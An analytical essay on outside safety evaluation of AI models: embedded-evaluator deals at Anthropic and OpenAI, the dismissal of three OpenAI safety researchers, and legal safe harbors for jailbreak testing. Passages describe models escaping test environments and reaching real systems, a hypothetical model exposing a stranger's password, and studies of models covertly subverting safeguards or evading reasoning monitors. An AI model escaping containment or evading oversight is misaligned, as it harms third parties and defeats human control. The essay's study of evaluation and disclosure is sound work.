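METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Readers could not have learned about this worry from a confidentiality clause. They should allow for some softening of the language because of it, although they can't tell how much.

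The softened report still hurt OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, it helped lead to the first great national panic over AI safety.

### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It also said companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

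Those last two conditions left a lot to negotiate. A company could give evaluators complete editorial independence but limit their report to a very narrow subject.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, left even more open. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but according to Reuters, the accord did not specify how the companies should conduct these reviews. Trump has called it "morally binding". If a company refused to admit an evaluator, the evaluator could complain that the company had broken its word, but neither the pledges nor the accord gave the evaluator a contract to sue on.

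Researchers proposed stricter terms in a public letter on September 18. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions for an evaluator to be "meaningfully independent". Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should refuse any payment or reward that depends on its findings. The researchers also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 100 researchers had signed the letter that day, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and more than 200 had signed by mid-October.

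As AFP quotes it, the payment condition would let a developer pay an evaluator a fixed fee, so an evaluator could meet the condition and still depend on the developer for its next contract.

### Who controls the report

Within weeks, the companies and the evaluators were arguing over what "without editorial control" meant. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the parties had discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

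Such measures can make safety problems harder to find. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager to an evaluator while a colleague sits in the room. The ban on working at two companies would make it harder for an evaluator to notice that both have the same fault.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open that it accurately described some. Anthropic said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. One person familiar with the talks said they appeared to have moved in the evaluators' favour by October 8.

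OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The review of its monitoring system that summer had not followed that practice, because METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

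The two sides also disagree about what counts as a secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A promise to redact only trade secrets therefore does little to resolve this disagreement unless someone other than the company can challenge its redactions.

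### Anthropic's terms for METR and Faculty

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

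METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). The exclusion of architecture could matter a good deal for safety. In the summer of 2026, some AI company employees worried about new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps, making it harder to monitor. METR could observe that a model had become harder to monitor but might not be allowed to see the design change that caused it.

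METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

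Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was supposed to be Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced on September 18 that Faculty would evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

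The announcement did not settle the terms that matter most for a private warning. Anthropic wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and that it was still working out many of the details. Anthropic has not said publicly which tier Faculty is in. In October it described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If Faculty is in the lowest tier, Anthropic can stop it from publishing, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

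The two evaluators also have different sources of funding. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, although in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources". METR uses its own funds and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives, but its critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

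Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also chief technology officer of Accenture, which helps businesses and governments deploy AI. A warning that delayed a model's release could therefore inconvenience Accenture's clients. Whether Faculty meets the open letter's condition on commercial business depends on what else Accenture sells to Anthropic or buys from it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

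OpenAI's agreements of November 16 differ between evaluators. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the company's announcement and adds details from the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Subject and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redaction |
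| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

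Apollo's team has the most closely defined job, which is to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will find that promise hard to check because it can't see what OpenAI withholds. OpenAI did let Apollo describe these limits in public, whereas the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 made the terms of an agreement confidential.

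METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this arrangement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had written in October that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

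Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and correct undesired behaviour during training, so they'll be assessing a process they are also helping to improve. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Still, the arrangement may work very well as a channel for private warnings, because the people who can fix a fault will hear about it first.

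Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees the evaluators may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Von Arx pointed out that none of the four has access to the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Thezvi added that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

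OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is vague enough for that to be true. The agreements fall well short of "employee-like access", because an employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without permission, but they are a large improvement on the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra before release.

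### When an employee tells Apollo something

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. It also agreed not to publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

In the hypothetical case, an engineer at the developer recorded Monday's break-in as a minor fault in the evaluator's set-up and closed the entry. To see how the rule would work, suppose the developer also has an embedded evaluator working on Apollo's terms, and the engineer wants to tell her that his team has closed a dozen similar entries the same way.

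She first has to find out whether the developer has authorised him to speak to her. If it hasn't, she must bring the developer in before they discuss anything substantive. An engineer who had hoped to speak discreetly would probably drop the matter then.

If the engineer is on the list, he and the evaluator can talk, and she can use what he says to decide where to look next. The rule restricts what she publishes, so she can also take the concern straight to the developer's management. She should first consider the risk to the engineer, because management may wonder how she knew.

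If she wants to publish the finding, she can try to establish it without relying on him. If her agreed scope includes the monitoring records, she can find and count the closed entries herself. The records then support the finding, so she doesn't need to mention the conversation. The developer may ask her to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for her conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because the finding is unfavourable. She can tell readers how any redaction affects their ability to judge her work.

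If she can't get the records, she has to ask the developer to attest. The developer might confirm that the team closed the entries, which would be better evidence than a remark from an unnamed engineer and much harder for the company to disown later. It might also decline, which could mean that the claim is wrong, that the developer can't verify it, or that it is true and embarrassing. She can report that the developer declined to attest and that she therefore cannot vouch for its handling of incidents, but she can't reveal what the engineer said.

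Such a rule is reasonable because employees repeat rumours and misunderstand projects they don't work on, and a company can fairly object if an evaluator publishes their remarks as findings. Apollo's right to report a refusal also gives the company a reason not to refuse, since readers will wonder what it would not confirm.

But the rule gives the employee little protection. If only four people handle those entries and the evaluator has interviewed one of them, her request for an attestation practically identifies him. She could lower the risk by interviewing all four, or by asking for the records weeks before she asks for the attestation. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help more.

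### The three dismissals

OpenAI employees had recent reason to worry about such conversations. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Balesni says he was also involved in investigating the attack.

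The Wall Street Journal traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On September 1, The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team later called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

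OpenAI says that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In an October 9 statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

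The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

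Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets first. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers also wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

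Wang's case seems to have little to do with evaluators. She says the reason OpenAI gave was her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had needed that access for her work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

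Both sides agree that the researchers were dismissed after an investigation. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved app but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which implies that it played some part. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, or whether any of it reached an outsider. All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

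Readers have to take OpenAI's word that there was a more serious breach, and the researchers' word for what managers told them, because the researchers say OpenAI put nothing in writing. Korbak may well be right that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but here they hurt both sides and deleted what might have been the researchers' best evidence.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a narrow agreement with METR less than seven weeks later. According to thezvi, all three still object to the November terms, which they consider a retreat from Altman's promise and an easy way for OpenAI to hide what it wants. METR has meanwhile hired Greenblatt. OpenAI could keep him out of its offices where it has the power to approve an evaluator's team.

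### What employees can safely tell an evaluator

Korbak says he has heard from former colleagues who are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang fears that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Such fear would harm embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees can't see those grounds and have to guess what is allowed.

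An employee who talks to an evaluator is still bound by a confidentiality agreement with the employer, even if the evaluator has signed an NDA. Whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to government or to the employer's own managers, so they may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator. The employee's main protection is the employer's permission, and Balesni's account suggests that a general permission may offer little protection in a dispute. A careful employee would get written permission that names the evaluator, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they should use.

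OpenAI's list of authorised employees gives the people on it some proof that the company agreed to the conversation, but it doesn't help an employee who sees a problem and isn't on the list.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, except for excluded categories such as model architecture. Engineers who notice something odd can mention it to METR without first asking permission, provided they can recognise which information is excluded.

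Evaluators need clear permissions as well. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. An evaluator who presses an employee for details the employer has placed off limits could therefore also face a claim, even if it never publishes them. The evaluator can ask the developer to send all staff a written notice before the assessment begins, stating what they may discuss, which channels they may use and that the company will not punish them for honest mistakes about the limits. Korbak has asked for such clear rules since his dismissal.

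## Legal protection for researchers who test without a contract

Commissioned evaluators can negotiate permission before they start, but an independent researcher has only the terms of service, which the developer wrote for ordinary customers. She is as free as anyone to send a private warning, but to explain the fault she usually has to say how she found it, and her method may have broken the terms or, less often, the law.

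### How testing breaks the terms of service

A developer's terms usually require customers to follow a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that the policies of leading developers prohibited much of what safety testing involves. They banned "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and generating hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. Researchers have to request such content to test whether a model will produce it. Stanford HAI notes that company policies did not allow jailbreaks even to assess threats to US national security.

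A breach lets the developer sue or close the account. A contract suit is rarely worth bringing, since the developer would have to prove a loss and a few hundred prompts cost it very little. Closing an account is much easier. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its model plagiarised images. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

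This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out people who never started such research because they feared the consequences, and that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. But the incentive it describes matters for private warnings, because researchers worried about their accounts may study milder faults and leave the most dangerous ones alone.

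Researchers can avoid suspension by testing open-weight models, which they download and run on their own machines. This doesn't help someone who has found a fault in a model available only through the developer's website.

### When testing might count as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it lets victims sue. Researchers have long worried that breaking a website's terms could count as exceeding authorised access.

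The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department's rules forbade using the database for that purpose, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who jailbreaks a model to get a forbidden answer would not exceed her authorised access, because she is allowed to use the computer that provides it.

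The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, so a developer could still argue that its terms or safeguards do. That argument would be stronger against a researcher whose prompts extracted another customer's files than against one whose prompts produced an offensive poem.

Opening a new account after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation when it kept using them after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who returns under another name after a clear written ban would be in a similar position.

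A company that sues under the Act usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2022 law review article by Riana Pfefferkorn on whether the cost of fixing a fault a researcher reported counts towards those losses. If it does, the more serious the fault, the easier it is for the company to sue the researcher.

At least one AI developer has called testing hacking. In 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss part of *The New York Times*' copyright suit, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence. The Times was suing OpenAI rather than privately reporting a safety problem, but the allegation could reasonably have made researchers nervous.

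### The Justice Department's policy

To qualify as good-faith security research under the Department of Justice's 2022 policy, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm. She must also use the findings mainly to make that kind of machine or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the computers' owners does not qualify.

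Under the same policy, breaking a restriction in terms of service does not by itself justify charges. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act. If the specialists advise against a charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General, and in some cases get approval, before bringing it.

The rule about terms of service helps AI researchers most because it applies whatever they are studying, while the protection for good-faith research covers only security flaws. HackerOne (2025), which runs programmes for outsiders to report faults to businesses, told the White House's science office that the policy does not explicitly cover tests for toxic content or other harms unrelated to security. The company had previously asked the department to amend the policy.

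The department said in 2024 that it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which campaigned for such protections. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, was still working without further guidance in January 2026. She said the existing policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

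Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that states can still prosecute under their own computer-crime laws. California, home to several of the largest developers, has such a law. The federal policy is only an instruction to prosecutors, and a later attorney general can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

### The Copyright Office's decision on jailbreaks

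Section 1201 bans bypassing technical locks on software and other copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's recommendation, and security researchers already have one.

In the Copyright Office's triennial rulemaking that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to test whether models are trustworthy. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) says that the council, which is an industry group, and a group of academics wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research beyond security and safety, including tests for bias. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office denied the request.

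The Copyright Office's reasons for refusing the exemption were more helpful to researchers than the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which is run by people close to the campaign, says the Office concluded that three common techniques do not breach section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, as attributing researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to the section. The Office also found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred much research, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

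That reading of the law gives a researcher a good answer to a threatening letter about jailbreaks, but it may not bind a court, and it does not cover every technique. Someone who breaks the encryption on a developer's app to study how its model treats different ethnic groups could still violate section 1201, because that research may fall outside the security exemption. The Office's view of new accounts applies only to copyright law, so a researcher who returns after a ban may be safe under section 1201 and still face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

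The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the U.S. Copyright Office, had supported an AI exemption. One could next be granted in October 2027. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one concerning medical device repair, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It also grouped requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Renewal would keep the security exemption in force until October 2030 but would not extend it to other AI research.

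### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

Because the law left researchers' protection uncertain, Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that developers promise that protection themselves. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter published with the proposal.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims under section 1201, and waive its terms of service as far as the research required. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The most important condition, according to the paper, is that the developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, so a researcher could defend her conduct in court even if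 the developer disapproved of it.

Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts. It would also explain and review suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In a more detailed sketch, researchers would register their plans in advance, including the sensitive subjects they meant to raise. If the developer's software then flagged an account, staff could compare its activity with the plan. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision within perhaps 30 days.

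In return, researchers would agree to test only systems the policy covered, avoid disrupting services or harming users, and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed someone else's data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal law. The paper warns that asking a model to generate certain images can be a crime in some places, whatever the purpose, and a developer cannot give its customers permission to commit a crime.

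### What developers have adopted

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbor, which had covered security research, to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues compared the main developers' terms as of early 2024 and considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, although its exact scope remained unclear.

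| Developer | What it protected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, model vulnerability research and academic safety research | Unclear limits |
| Anthropic | Security research | Anthropic alone decided what counted as good faith |
| Meta | Research on security and privacy faults in Llama 2 | Meta alone decided what counted as good faith |
| Cohere | Deliberate attacks on its model, if the tester immediately reported harmful outputs | No promise not to sue |
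| Google, Inflection, Midjourney | No legal safe harbor | |

Progress since then has been modest. In January 2026, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy still defined good-faith research as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. It also limited researchers to what was reasonably needed to prove that one existed. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and asked only to coordinate the timing, but its terms also prohibited them from disclosing a vulnerability to anyone without notice from the company.

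Such a policy suits someone who has found a way into Anthropic's servers, but it fits less well when a researcher finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of fifty. She has to repeat the test many times to establish that rate, and a strict reader of the policy might say that a single example would have proved the fault.

OpenAI also selects outside testers through an application process and runs a separate programme for safety and misuse research. These programmes give accepted researchers clearer permission, but the company chooses who gets in. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers had the strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped.

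### HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. The promise resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne cites work by several of the same researchers.

A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, to refrain from legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. These commitments cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne's summary includes no promise not to suspend accounts, so researchers should not assume that they also have a technical safe harbor, which would protect them from suspension.

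HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* can protect researchers who probe a model's behaviour, look for unintended outputs, try to get round its safeguards or test how it responds to unusual inputs. They don't need to show that the fault is a security hole, which is the main advance on the Justice Department's policy. They must act in good faith, which rules out extortion. They must also test only the systems that the company adopting *Safe Harbor* has listed as open to testing, because adopting it doesn't add to that list.

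HackerOne also says that neither side in a dispute should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that if they can't agree, they should look to established practice in security research. A company should not withdraw protection retroactively. Protection should also begin when the researcher starts work rather than when she submits a report, because if she has to accept new terms when she reports a fault, she may already have done the risky part.

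These rules matter because small changes in wording can weaken a promise considerably. IBM's (2025) safe harbor for security research follows the Justice Department's definition almost word for word, but requires researchers to avoid harming IBM as well as individuals and the public. IBM probably meant harm to its computers, but a company could argue that an embarrassing report harms it too.

Each company has to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas the older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. If a company has opted in, its HackerOne page displays a badge. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer in its announcement but doesn't say whether Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. A researcher should look for the badge and save a copy of the page before she starts testing.

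### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a promise closer to both halves of the 2024 proposal. Companies sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to these models after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Closing an evaluator's account would naturally count as technical retaliation.

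Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk. By comparison, the contract excerpts that OpenAI published for its commissioned evaluators set no deadline.

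Developers select these evaluators using published criteria, so an independent researcher who opens an ordinary account and starts testing is not clearly one of them. She could apply, but she can't count on the promise until the developer accepts her. Even then, the code gives her no clear right to sue a signatory that breaks its promise. She could complain to the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees compliance with the AI Act, or cite the code in her defence if the developer sued her.

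### When a test harms somebody else

A developer can waive only its own claims. However generous its policy, it cannot authorise a researcher's test to enter a stranger's server.

HackerOne's promise of support helps a little. The company might confirm to a court that it had authorised the research, which would show that the researcher had a legitimate purpose. But as HackerOne describes it, the promise does not clearly cover her legal fees or any damages. The software platform GitHub takes a more practical approach in its bug bounty programme. It passes details of a report to an affected third party only after that party has committed not to sue, and reveals the researcher's identity only with her written permission. This works when the third party needs the information and has suffered no harm, but a business that has already lost customer data has less reason to give up its right to sue.

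This concern is more than theoretical. In the incidents of summer 2026, models that outside organisations were testing reached real systems. The people whose systems were affected had no contract with anyone involved and cannot sue a model.

The organisation running the test is the most obvious defendant in a negligence claim. Leaving a test environment connected to the internet is fairly good evidence that the organisation failed to take reasonable care. The developer could also be a defendant, especially if it supplied a version without safeguards and knew that similar models had left their test environments. After those incidents became public, neither could easily argue that another was unforeseeable.

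But such a lawsuit could still be hard to win. American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage, and the cost of investigating a break-in may be such a loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is also hard to apply because it generally requires intentional access. A tester who meant to keep the model in a simulation did not intend to enter a real server, though one who saw the model get out and let it continue would have a much weaker defence. If the tester is a government body, such as UK AISI, special rules on suing governments may also apply.

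The injured party also needs to find out what happened, and may need to change a password that day. The tester and the developer hold the logs, and both may prefer to settle the matter quietly. A private warning to the developer therefore does not fulfill any duty the tester owes to the injured party.

Commissioned evaluators can ask the developer to share the cost of claims, and some will have insurance. An independent researcher usually has no contract to negotiate and no insurance. The developer's terms are unlikely to help her. Anthropic's terms, for example, disclaim any warranty that its products are secure or reliable, according to CyberScoop.

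Only a statute could remove a third party's legal claim without that party's consent. Latvia's defence ministry proposed a law along these lines in July 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The draft would let researchers probe the systems of essential service providers and other regulated organisations, and access only the data needed to find a vulnerability. It would suit a person looking for faults in those systems better than someone whose AI agent entered the systems by accident.

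### Misuse and the problem of judging good faith

Developers have a serious objection to this legal protection. Someone trying to build a weapon may type the same prompts as a researcher checking whether a model would help build one. If the developer promises not to act against researchers, the person trying to build the weapon will claim to be a researcher.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal safe harbor protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. The developer could still sue someone who acted on the model's instructions or never reported the fault. Criminal law would apply in either case. This seems right for lawsuits, because a court has time to look at a researcher's notes, her report and what she did with the results, and the developer loses little by waiting.

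The reply is weaker for account suspensions. A developer that sees someone extracting instructions for a nerve agent has to decide within minutes whether to suspend the account, before anyone can know whether a report will follow. The paper concedes that telling legitimate research from malicious use is the main challenge for the technical safe harbor. Registration in advance would help, and the paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for misuse under their access keys. But the scheme it sketches gives weight to affiliation with a recognised institution, which would disadvantage talented amateurs.

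A sensible compromise for the most dangerous fields would let the developer suspend an account before reviewing the case, provided that a person reviews it quickly and restores the account if the research was genuine. Prompts that test for bias, flattery or bad medical advice are of very little use to an attacker, so a developer seems to have no need to suspend a registered researcher for them.

There is a separate dispute over who decides what counts as good faith. A company that reserves the decision for itself can quickly reject a bad actor, but it can also reject a critic, and researchers can't know beforehand how they will be treated. HackerOne's appeal to established practice is better, although AI research has less established practice than computer security does. Longpre and colleagues wrote that definitions of good faith might need to change as models create new risks, and that the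 trade-off between wider testing and misuse deserved more empirical study. A developer could reasonably start with a narrow promise of protection and widen it as it learns how people use it, but in most cases developers have not widened theirs.

### The independent researcher in the hypothetical case

On Wednesday the researcher finds the working notes that the model posted in a public repository. Suppose the notes identify the logistics company and show where the model found the password. Reading them is very unlikely to break any law. She should be careful about republishing them, because someone who learns a trade secret by accident can be liable for disclosing it if they have reason to know it is a trade secret. The model's code name probably isn't one, but the notes may contain other information that is.

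She was right not to try the password. Logging in to confirm that it worked would have been unauthorised access to a stranger's computer, which no promise from the developer could have covered.

Her own test broke the developer's terms, so the developer could close her account. A lawsuit looks unlikely to succeed because she used an account she was entitled to use and, in the Copyright Office's view, jailbreak prompts do not violate section 1201. Federal prosecutors would also have little interest in her, because a breach of terms is not enough for a charge and an agent trying to leave a network is close to an ordinary security problem. If she had been testing for political bias, only the first of those two reasons would apply.

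The riskiest part of her experiment is her computer's internet connection, which is easy to overlook because the simulated network runs locally. She has to be online because the model runs on the developer's servers. If her computer could reach the whole internet, and the model had left the simulated network even once, she could have been in the same position as the nonprofit, without an NDA to allocate the cost or an organisation to pay it. Before running the test again, she should allow connections only to the developer's service and check her records to make sure nothing got out.

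She then has two parties to warn. The logistics company should come first, because anyone who reads the notes can find the password. The nonprofit had to worry about its NDA before sending even a two-line notice, but she hasn't signed one and can write to the company that afternoon. She should tell it where the password is and that she has not used it, and keep a record of the message and her own activity in case the company suspects her of the break-in. She knows what the notes say but not yet who was running the model, so she doesn't need to accuse the developer.

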